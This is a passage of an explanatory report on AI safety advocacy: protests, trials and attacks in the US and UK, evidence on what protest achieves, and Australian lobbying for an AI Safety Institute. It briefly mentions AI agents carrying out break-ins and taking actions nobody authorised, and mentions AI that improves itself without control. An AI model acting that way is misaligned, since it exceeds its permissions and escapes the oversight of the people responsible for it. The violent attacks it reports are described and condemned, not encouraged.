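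The experiment measured whether donors got access, not whether they changed policy. But it suggests that a volunteer who asks to see a member of Congress will usually meet a junior staffer. Because staff advise the member, such meetings can still help campaigns with little money, but those campaigns will probably need more of them.

### Parliaments with strict parties

Phone calls from constituents may have less effect on votes in the British or Australian parliament than in Michigan's legislature. British parties appoint whips, who tell MPs how to vote and can punish those who refuse. In July 2024, Labour suspended seven of its MPs for voting against the government on a limit to child benefits. Australia's Labor Party is stricter and can expel members who vote against an agreed position. A backbencher who agrees with the callers may therefore still vote with the party.

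The government also controls most of the time for debating bills. American campaigners can try to build a majority one legislator at a time, but in Britain a bill like Sobel's can fail without a vote on its contents. Campaigners in such parliaments mainly need to persuade ministers, either directly or through backbenchers who raise the issue inside their party. Signatures from governing-party MPs are especially useful because ministers depend on those MPs' support.

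The amount of other mail legislators receive also matters. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members for about 1.4 million people, or one for every 3,500 or so residents, so a few emails can stand out. A British MP represents about 100,000 people and a member of the US House more than 700,000. Smoking and bullying bills are also simpler and easier to support than a ban on superintelligence, which would affect national security and some of the world's richest companies.

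Contacting MPs can still be useful under party discipline. Parties sometimes let MPs vote freely, and rarely stop MPs from asking questions, joining debates or signing statements. Independents have no party whip, so the American results are most likely to carry over to them, particularly in the Australian Senate, where the government often needs their votes.

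## What do street protests and disruption achieve?

AI safety protests have grown from a handful of people in 2023 to roughly 1,000 at a London march in November 2026. The protests have attracted press coverage and volunteers, but there is no good evidence that any of them changed what a government or an AI company does. Hunger strikes and blockades have led to court cases and a little press coverage. Research on much larger movements finds that peaceful protest can win votes for a cause, while violence can reduce its support at the polls.

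### From a few hecklers to a thousand marchers

PauseAI held its first protests in May 2023. Fortune reports that the first was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, but PauseAI's list includes protests at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier. By February 2024 the group had held 13 protests, including one at Bletchley Park during the first international summit on AI safety.

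The protest crowds were tiny. *I checked out one of biggest anti AI* (2026), a repost of an MIT Technology Review report, describes two or three people heckling an audience of hundreds at a London talk by Sam Altman in May 2023. The small protest outside DeepMind's London office two years later felt like a significant escalation by comparison.

Protesters' demands have become more specific. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, which advertised an international protest in October 2023, asked governments not to let companies build superintelligence and asked companies to support a pause in principle. In December 2025, PauseAI protested in Amsterdam to get ASML to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence (PauseAI, 2025). ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can produce the most advanced AI chips.

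In San Francisco, a campaign called Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause development if all the others credibly do the same. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) describes its March 2026 march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A company would have to pause only if its rivals also agreed to, so this promise is easier to make than a promise to stop alone. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that by September the marchers also wanted a global treaty and a local "AI state of emergency".

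| Date | Place | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | London | A few dozen | *I checked out one of biggest anti AI* |
| December 2025 | Amsterdam | About 25 | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Tech Newsday |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens | Africanews |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Roughly 1,000 | ETV Bharat |

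About 100 people demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February 2026, after a PauseAI conference inside the building. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told members of the parliament there that history might record "the biggest moral failure of government that ever occurred", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. PauseAI reports that one member agreed with the campaigners but said she could not act without public support.

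Counts of the same march vary widely. Pull the Plug, which organised the February march in London with PauseAI, put attendance over the whole day at 500. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, an unfriendly Spectator piece, Evans (2026) counted 100 at the opening rally. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that "thousands" had marched, which no other count supports. The November figure is also uncertain, as Yeni Şafak reported only "hundreds".

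The director of PauseAI's British branch claims that its protests have doubled in size about every seven months (Miller, 2026, *One year of PauseAI UK*). A commenter objected that turnout had not grown steadily and that only about half of the February marchers came for PauseAI. Miller agreed that nobody should take the seven-month figure literally. If turnout grew from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, that would mean doubling every five months, but growth to only 500 would mean doubling every 12 months.

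Miller hopes that a serious AI accident will one day bring a million people to Westminster. Without one, a movement of 1,000 that doubled every seven months would take almost six years to reach a million. In early 2026, the British branch had about 20 volunteers who gave it more than three hours a month and perhaps 100 who reliably came to events.

Alarming news alone doesn't bring large crowds to protests. The September march in San Francisco, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, drew fewer people than the one in March, though its being on a Thursday may have kept some away. Miller finds that attendance depends strongly on how much work the organisers put in. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that nearly everyone at that protest knew someone else who was going, despite the leafleting. If that is right, a campaign's early growth depends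 more on its members' friends than on the millions who tell pollsters they are worried.

### The coalition march of February 2026

The February march brought together groups that had often been at odds. PauseAI worries mainly about extinction, while Pull the Plug focuses on harm from existing AI. Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, also took part, and an environmental group that opposes new data centres supported the march. The march went from OpenAI's London office past the offices of Meta, DeepMind and Google.

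The marchers agreed that AI development should slow down and that the public should have more say in it. According to PauseAI (2026), they wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that they also asked the British government to support a global pause on frontier research and to carry out the decisions of citizens' assemblies on AI.

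The marchers disagreed about what needed to stop, so they could agree on a slogan more easily than on legislation. Transformer met illustrators who feared that AI would copy and replace their work, people worried about data centres' use of water, and a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. Speakers criticised the power of large technology companies and warned about autonomous weapons. A pause on more powerful models would do little for an illustrator whose work existing models already imitate, and strict copyright rules would not prevent a company from building superintelligence.

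In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but otherwise thinks AI will be good for humanity, complains that general hostility to big technology companies overshadowed the few references to extinction. The marcher happily chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but not "Techbros, back in the basement!", and would probably avoid another march that PauseAI organised jointly with a group like Pull the Plug. According to a commenter, PauseAI's British members later had a long argument about the word "techbro".

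The march ended with an assembly, where people discussed their concerns in small groups. At one table of six, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. People at another table agreed that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Unlike members of a proper citizens' assembly, who are selected to represent the population, everyone here had already chosen to protest against AI.

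The joint march's breadth probably brought in more people than it put off. The march was several times larger than PauseAI's London protest the previous summer, and Miller says the two main groups were equally represented. But a clear demand also attracts people. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining a San Francisco march in July because it demanded a conditional pause, and says a march against AI in general would have had no appeal. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug held separate London marches that autumn, two weeks apart. PauseAI's drew more people than the joint march had, if the count of 1,000 is right, though AI was also much more in the news by then.

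The Independent, the Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review covered the joint march, according to Miller. A PauseAI volunteer thought that war in Iran and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had taken attention away from it. None of this shows whether readers changed their minds. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei supported a slowdown in September, but they did so after break-ins by AI agents and a public resignation, so the marches were probably not the main reason.

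### Hunger strikes and blockades

Some protesters have gone on hunger strike to make themselves harder to ignore. In autumn 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began one outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded that Amodei meet him and call for an end to AI development. Reichstadter ended it after 30 days without a reply, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Michaël Trazzi, now an organiser of Stop the AI Race, held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. A hunger strike puts pressure on a company only if the public pays attention and sympathises with the striker.

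Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI led to criminal charges. Levy (2025) reported that three members, including Reichstadter, appeared in court that November after chaining themselves to the doors, but the court postponed the case. In early December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former college teacher, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. On 22 February 2025, protesters chained and locked OpenAI's front door and sat in front of it. Police said they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but Kaufmyn and others refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

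Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. Her lawyers also wanted Altman to give evidence, and a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena on stage in November 2025. This made national headlines, but the court cancelled the subpoena the next month. Russell testified as an expert witness, but the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four charges. The judge dismissed one of them, interference with a business, because of free speech concerns.

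Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, plus fines that she could work off through 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She had faced up to a year in jail.

The trial was disappointing as publicity. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to Stop AI's press conference on the morning the trial was due to begin. Stop AI had begun to protest outside City Hall instead, because, as Kaufmyn put it, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". After two years of confronting companies, some of the most radical protesters were trying to influence legislators, as ControlAI does by meeting with them.

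### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner then disappeared. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence, though Reichstadter still appeared with the group before Kaufmyn's trial.

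On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Moreno-Gama allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene and a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors, and threatened to burn the building down. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

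Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

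Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Fortune that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that frightened people are more dangerous alone than in a movement that gives them something peaceful to do. Both effects could be real, and one case isn't enough to tell which is larger. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism against technology at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

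Some of the violence was about data centres, not extinction. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) reports that four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Nobody died in either attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, considers both attacks terrorism but found no coordinated campaign behind them.

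In September, vandals in Montreal damaged the offices of two AI organisations. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that they left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that one target was Mila, the research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio warns about extinction from AI, so the vandals attacked an institution closely linked to the campaign for AI safety.

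### What research on protest suggests

No published study appears to have measured how an AI protest affects opinion, votes or policy. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That finding could help protesters choose a message, but it doesn't show whether protests work.

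Protests tend to be largest where people already support the cause, so studies of other movements have to separate the effect of protests from that existing support. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) did this using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in more than 500 places. Rain reduced attendance in some counties, while others that had been equally likely to get rain stayed dry. Because chance determined where it rained that day, comparing these counties works much like a random experiment.

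Counties with dry weather on the day of the Tea Party protests later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Their representatives also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester led to an estimated 7 to 14 additional Republican votes.

At that rate, London's 1,000 marchers would add 7,000 to 14,000 votes, or about 11 to 22 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies, which would rarely decide a seat. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters near their own homes and a major party to vote for, and British AI campaigners have neither. The Tea Party's rallies also helped to build local groups that stayed active, which is a more useful lesson for British campaigners. PauseAI UK already plans local groups that would give talks, lobby MPs and organise transport to protests.

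In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. They probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. News coverage of nonviolent protests tended to emphasise civil rights, while coverage of violent ones tended to emphasise crime and disorder.

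A few attacks by individuals are unlikely to affect an election as the unrest of 1968 did, but they can similarly draw attention away from a movement's cause. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked, and journalists began asking her about the attack instead.

Wasow also found that nonviolent protest attracted the most attention when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Breaking the law peacefully does not guarantee the kind of confrontation that made civil rights protests national news. In San Francisco, for example, the police offered Stop AI's protesters a place on the pavement.

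Stop AI might still help PauseAI through the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this effect with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and about another group that was either moderate or radical. When the other group used radical tactics, the moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison and gained support. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

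Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result from outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support. But the study had no comparison group, and a UN climate summit took place that month, so other news may explain part of the rise.

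These results don't contradict Wasow's. Someone may like a moderate group better after seeing a radical one and still vote for a politician who promises order. The effect requires people to have heard of both groups and to be able to tell them apart. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were already well known in Britain. PauseAI and Stop AI are much less well known and have similar names. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI had to explain that the suspect was not one of its activists.

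## How have Australian groups campaigned?

Australian campaigners on AI risk have mostly lobbied the government directly. The main group, a small charity called Good Ancestors, writes submissions, briefs politicians and organises letters from experts, usually just before a government decision. In 2023 it asked the government to recognise the risk of extinction. By 2025 it was arguing mainly that safety rules would help Australians trust AI enough to use it. Churches, a mining billionaire's foundation, an independent MP and creative workers have also campaigned on AI, but only PauseAI Australia makes extinction its main public message.

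### Good Ancestors and its coalition

Good Ancestors lobbies for Australian policies against global catastrophes, including pandemics, and spends about 80% of its effort on AI safety. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on cyber security, counter-terrorism and the response to COVID-19. He has also been a senior political adviser.

The charity has close ties to effective altruism, the movement whose Infrastructure Fund paid for the University of Queensland's 2024 survey on AI risk. Sadler sits on the board or advisory board of Effective Altruism Australia. His colleague Luke Freeman used to run Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Another colleague, Emily Grundy, researched AI governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

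Much of the charity's money comes from abroad. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended two grants to it totalling $582,000 over two years. The blog Astral Codex Ten's grant programme gave Sadler $65,000 for policy advocacy, according to *Good Ancestors*, a page on a wiki about the blog. Britain's AI Security Institute paid for some of the charity's research on new AI risks. Good Ancestors says Australia's charity laws and shortage of large donors make it hard to raise money at home. It doesn't want more than half of its funding to come from one donor, so it has to raise at least as much elsewhere as the roughly $291,000 a year it gets from Open Philanthropy.

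Good Ancestors also coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a coalition that publishes open letters, and Sadler is its spokesman. The charity calls its two kinds of work "inside game" and "outside game". In one 12-month period, it held roughly ten times as many meetings with elected officials as before, including some with more senior ministers. Officials said they had heard similar ideas elsewhere, which the charity took as a sign that its outside work was reaching them.

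Groups that make the same proposal to an official have not always arrived at it independently, though the official may think they have. When two branches of the Uniting Church in Australia campaigned on AI, they named three partners: Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety and Global Shield, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. Sadler leads Good Ancestors, speaks for Australians for AI Safety and is on a board or advisory board of Global Shield.

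### The 2023 letter and workshops

The coalition's first letter, in July 2023, went to Ed Husic, the industry minister, during his department's consultation on AI. Its signatories asked him to do four things:

- recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI
- address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside known ones
- work with other countries on international rules
- support research on AI safety

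Sadler complained that Husic had dismissed such risks as "darkly negative", according to Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023). He pointed out that António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, had urged governments to take experts' warnings about an existential threat seriously. Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum in Melbourne, was disappointed that the government's 42-page discussion paper left out what she called the main thing people were talking about.

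Good Ancestors also held workshops in cities including Brisbane and Perth to help people write their own submissions. About 50 people had attended one by the time the letter came out. Roughly three-quarters said they were likely to make a submission, and around 70% said they probably wouldn't have done so without the workshop. If three-quarters of the 50 made a submission, the workshops contributed to about 38 of the 510 the department received, or 7%.

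That is a large share for a few evenings' work. The number of submissions is therefore a poor measure of public concern, because a small, organised group can noticeably increase it. The department could learn more from the arguments in these submissions than from their number.

### The Senate inquiry of 2024

A year later, the coalition had a more specific request, that the government keep a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Australia and other participants had agreed there to create or expand AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and advise governments. Campaigners could now make their request without first convincing the government that AI might cause extinction.

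Australian groups made submissions to the Senate's inquiry into AI. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) summarises the charity's submission, which warned about misuse and loss of control. The charity proposed an institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on their safety and work with similar bodies abroad. More than 40 Australian AI experts also called for an institute in a joint submission through the coalition.

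Sadler then testified with Soroush Pour, head of the start-up Harmony Intelligence. Pour warned of grave risks to public safety but also told the senators that an institute could help create "a powerful new export industry". His company tests AI models for laboratories and governments, so it stood to gain from such an industry. Microsoft's representative, Lee Hickin, also supported Australia joining the international network of institutes. Microsoft had little reason to object, since an institute that only tests and advises can't stop a company from releasing a model.

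Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* reports that the independent senator David Pocock said "That seems very doable to me" after hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their AI safety institutes. Pocock later recommended an institute, but neither major party took a position on it.

Good Ancestors also responded to narrower government proposals in 2024. Its *Mandatory Guardrails* describes a submission on proposed binding rules for high-risk AI. The group supported strong duties for developers of the most advanced systems but thought a single set of rules for every developer and user would regulate some too much and others too little. In October, it told parliament's intelligence and security committee that AI would make cyberattackers far more capable, according to its *Cyber Security Legislative Package*.

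### The election scorecard

On 24 March 2025, the day before the federal budget, the coalition published an open letter to the next government. The signatories asked for an AI Safety Institute and an Australian AI Act that would make the proposed guardrails law. Australia was the only country that had signed the Seoul commitments without setting up an institute, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025). Sadler said this set a dangerous precedent.

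The timing gave minor parties and independents a reason to take an interest. Forecasts put the chance of a hung parliament, in which neither major party has a majority in the lower house, at about 40%. In that case, the government would have needed crossbench votes, and an independent's commitment could have become part of a deal.

The coalition asked parties and candidates whether they supported its two policies and published the answers as a scorecard. Supporters could use a tool on its website to email local candidates who hadn't yet answered. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the results as of 30 April:

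| Party or candidate | Position |
|---|---|
| Greens, Animal Justice Party, Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia, Trumpet of Patriots | Supported both policies |
| David Pocock and other independents | Supported both policies |
| Labor, then in government | No clear position |
| The Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties | Criticised Labor for inaction but took no clear position |
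| Libertarian Party | Generally opposed both as "government schemes" |

The policies had some appeal across the political spectrum, with supporters ranging from the left-wing Greens to the right-wing populist Trumpet of Patriots. The scorecard couldn't help voters choose between the only two groups likely to lead a government, but it could still influence how people ranked minor candidates on the ballot.

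The coalition says tens of thousands of Australians used the scorecard, a small fraction of the roughly 18 million enrolled voters. It would be more useful to know how many emailed a candidate, and how many candidates then took a position. Labor won a majority, so the crossbench didn't gain the power in the lower house that the campaign had hoped for.

The coalition sent the letter again on 14 May, this time to Tim Ayres, who started as industry minister that day, and his new assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. New ministers have to learn their subjects quickly, so this was a good time to send them a proposal. By then "hundreds" of experts, public figures and other citizens had signed, according to Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025). The letter came with a white paper in which Good Ancestors suggested hosting the next international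 AI summit in Australia and warned about mass unemployment and biological weapons.

### Research timed to government decisions

Good Ancestors often researches questions the government is already considering. In a pre-budget submission in January 2025, it told the Treasury that an AI safety institute would cost A$8 million to A$50 million a year. It compared this with the A$45 billion to A$600 billion that AI might add to the economy each year by 2030. The cost would be 0.001% to 0.1% of that amount.

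This comparison is generous, because most of the benefit wouldn't depend on the institute. The relevant measure is how much the institute would add to the benefit Australia gets from AI. On the least favourable figures, an institute costing A$50 million would pay for itself if it raised an annual benefit of A$45 billion by 0.11%. That is a small increase, but the submission's figures don't show that an institute would achieve it.

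In August 2025, the charity published a "stress test" of existing Australian law. The government had asked for an analysis of gaps in its rules, and the treasurer's Economic Reform Roundtable was about to debate AI. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had just recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails. Within Labor, Husic, by then a backbencher, wanted a comprehensive law, while Ayres preferred a lighter approach.

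The researchers asked 64 experts in AI and public policy to judge five threats from general-purpose AI. The experts thought four of the five had at least a realistic chance of causing harm in Australia within five years. Large majorities called current measures inadequate against each of the five, including 86% for misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and 80% for AI agents that take actions nobody authorised. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) compares making Australian businesses responsible for flaws inside AI models to making drivers install their own airbags.

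The experts' top priority was misuse of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They rated the likely harm as "severe", meaning 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or economic damage of A$2 billion to A$20 billion, though 42% chose "catastrophic", which began above those limits. A thousand deaths is about one Australian in 27,000, far fewer than people who worry about extinction have in mind.

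The experts chose to take part, so they are probably more worried than their colleagues, and at least one, Alexander Saeri, had publicly backed the scorecard. Still, the report's main point is about responsibility, and readers can check it without trusting the experts' estimates. Australia has regulators for medical devices and aviation, but it had none for general-purpose AI models.

The report also recommended strengthening existing regulators where they could handle a risk, which gave Ayres's side some support and made the report harder to dismiss as advocacy for one faction.

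After the government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals in AI safety and policy on how it should work. Some of them might apply for jobs at the institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that 58.2% wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and everyday harms such as bias. Another 30.6% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11.2% on everyday harms.

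Ninety per cent of respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off working at the institute, and more than half said the same of an annual budget below A$10 million. The range Good Ancestors had given the Treasury in January started lower, at A$8 million. Potential recruits have an interest in asking for a bigger budget, but the institute can't test advanced models without hiring them.

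### Trust, the economy and catastrophe

The coalition changed its main argument between 2023 and 2025. Its first letter opened with catastrophic and existential risks. By August 2024, Sadler was telling senators that the government would miss its economic goals for AI unless it could convince Australians that it was making AI safe. The March 2025 letter compared AI to aviation, where strict safety rules gave people the confidence to fly. The coalition presented an institute and an AI Act to Ayres and Charlton as ways to achieve the government's own productivity plans.

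The coalition drew much of its evidence for this argument from polls. It cited 2024 surveys by the Lowy Institute and the University of Queensland to show that the public was worried. In 2025 it added a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, in which only a third of Australians trusted AI systems and more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation. "If people do not trust AI, they will be reluctant to use it", said Terry Flew, a professor at the University of Sydney who signed the letter.

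The KPMG study also contains evidence against this claim. It found that 49% of Australian employees used AI at work, so many must use it without trusting it. Better safeguards might still encourage others to start. But few Australians had heard of the AI Safety Institute, the safeguard campaigners had asked for most often, two months after the government announced it.

The trust argument is politically useful because a minister responsible for economic growth can accept it without believing that AI might kill anyone. But people can come to trust AI more without AI becoming any safer, so a government that mainly wants more people to use AI might settle for visible measures that do little about the most dangerous models.

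Campaigners have also argued on national security grounds. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (The Strategist, April 2025) argued that Australia shouldn't break a commitment to allies such as Britain and South Korea while international norms were weakening. It also warned that other countries can use dependence as a bargaining chip. This argument suits defence officials, and as with the argument about trust, people can accept it without taking a view on extinction.

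### Synthetic DNA

The coalition made its narrowest request so far in a letter of May 2026. More than 120 experts, politicians and members of the public asked the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, to make it harder to obtain synthetic DNA and RNA for biological weapons. Her department is responsible because it issues permits to import biological material.

Researchers can order custom DNA by post. Large suppliers already screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but Australian import permits didn't require this. The signatories wanted Collins to block imports from suppliers that don't make these checks, prioritise higher-risk applicants for an existing background check, and review the system with the new AI Safety Institute. She could do this with existing powers under the Biosecurity Act 2015, according to Good Ancestors' *Experts call on Agriculture Minister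 to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026).

AI is relevant because it can supply the expertise that used to be the main obstacle. One AI model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems in virus laboratories. But someone who gets such help still needs physical materials, so a check on DNA orders can work even if all the AI model's safeguards fail. The check would not cover DNA made within Australia.

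Good Ancestors had included the same idea in its Senate submission two years earlier. The request is unusually easy to grant because it needs no new law, and most Australian researchers already buy from suppliers that make the checks. It also addresses one of the few ways AI could plausibly help someone kill huge numbers of people. Lotti Tajouri, a professor who supported the letter, called the use of AI to make microbes the "top worry for humankind survival".

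### Churches, Minderoo and Kate Chaney

The Uniting Church's campaign gave churchgoers a postcard to send to Ayres, or the same text to paste into an email. In it, the sender welcomed the AI Safety Institute and asked for the safety measures in the national AI plan, an AI Act with duties for developers, and mandatory reporting of serious harm. The sender also complained that technology companies were skewing the debate by playing down the dangers. The requests closely match those of Good Ancestors, but the church can reach many people who would not read an open letter from AI experts.

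The Minderoo Foundation, which the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest co-founded, has much better access to ministers. It set up SafeAI in late 2025 to bring researchers, civil society and decision-makers together, and has paid for polls on Australians' attitudes to AI. Its *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* also describes episodes it made with the news podcast The Squiz on subjects such as AI agents and national security.

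On 14 May 2026, SafeAI held a private discussion at Parliament House in Canberra. Ayres, Charlton, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and senior officials from the industry department attended. Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) lists seven priorities, including stronger privacy law, more money for the AI Safety Institute and a plan to attract data centres. It is subtitled "Unlocking adoption" and doesn't mention extinction, even though Minderoo's head of existential threats took part.

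Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Western Australia, campaigned from inside parliament. She published *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* in November 2025, the month the government announced one. She wanted the institute to be independent and well funded, and to monitor risks, work with other countries and advise existing regulators, but not to regulate AI itself. She held up Britain's funding of £66 million a year as the gold standard.

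Chaney's paper lists six risks of AI: deepfakes, lost privacy, weaker critical thinking, lost jobs, chatbots that encourage suicide and, last, "potentially longer-term existential threats to humankind". Chaney describes an AI takeover as catastrophic but unlikely, and argues that an Australian institute must also monitor harm that is already happening. Chaney later signed the letter on synthetic DNA.

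Her paper also shows how a poll result can change as campaigners and politicians repeat it. In March 2025, the coalition said eight in ten Australians wanted their country to lead on international AI governance. Chaney, who links to the University of Queensland's page about the same 2024 survey, puts the figure at nine in ten. Either figure supports her point, but a minister's staff could use such a mistake to cast doubt on the rest of her paper.

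### PauseAI Australia

PauseAI Australia says openly that it fears human extinction. Two volunteers, Michael and Peter, run it. They want the government to advocate an international treaty that would pause the development of AI smarter than humans until there is a credible plan to make it safe. PauseAI points to Australia's support for the ban on whaling and for the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer as evidence that a middle-sized country can influence international treaties.

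The group is very small, and its newsletter reached 70 subscribers in January 2026. When it ran a stall at a local festival, 34 people stopped to talk for more than a minute. In September 2025, it petitioned the House of Representatives for mandatory safety tests and a treaty. The petition got 168 signatures in 30 days, which was enough for an official reply from the minister.

For the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, PauseAI Australia joined groups in 14 other countries to ask for binding safety standards and "red lines", such as a ban on AI that improves itself without control. The campaign collected 2,000 signatures and sent 2,000 emails to policymakers across all 15 countries. The Australian group logged 70 of each. The website for the Australian petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026), shows 6,796 signatures, but this is more than PauseAI's total for all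 15 countries, so it is a poor guide to support in Australia.

PauseAI Australia has achieved more by asking politicians questions at public events. When asked in public in November 2025, Pocock agreed to sign the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. According to PauseAI, that question and volunteers' emails led five politicians to sign by the end of the year. At a book event in February 2026, a volunteer asked Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, whether researchers' predictions of existential risk meant that AI development should have red lines. Leigh said yes, according to PauseAI. His answer doesn't commit the government to anything, but campaigners can quote it in later meetings.

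Other efforts have had no success so far. In July 2025, a volunteer asked the federal police and the attorney-general to investigate whether OpenAI had broken Australia's law against biological weapons. The complaint got some media attention, but neither office replied. In February 2025, newspapers also covered a protest in Melbourne against the lack of attention to safety at an AI summit in Paris.

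### Creative workers and consumers

Campaigns for creative workers appear to have mobilised more Australians than those on catastrophic risk. Over 4,000 people and organisations have signed *Open letter: Australia's creators are not a tech subsidy*, from ARIA, the recording industry's association. The signatories include songwriters, authors and artists who object to AI companies training models on their work. They have an immediate financial interest, and their industry bodies can contact them directly.

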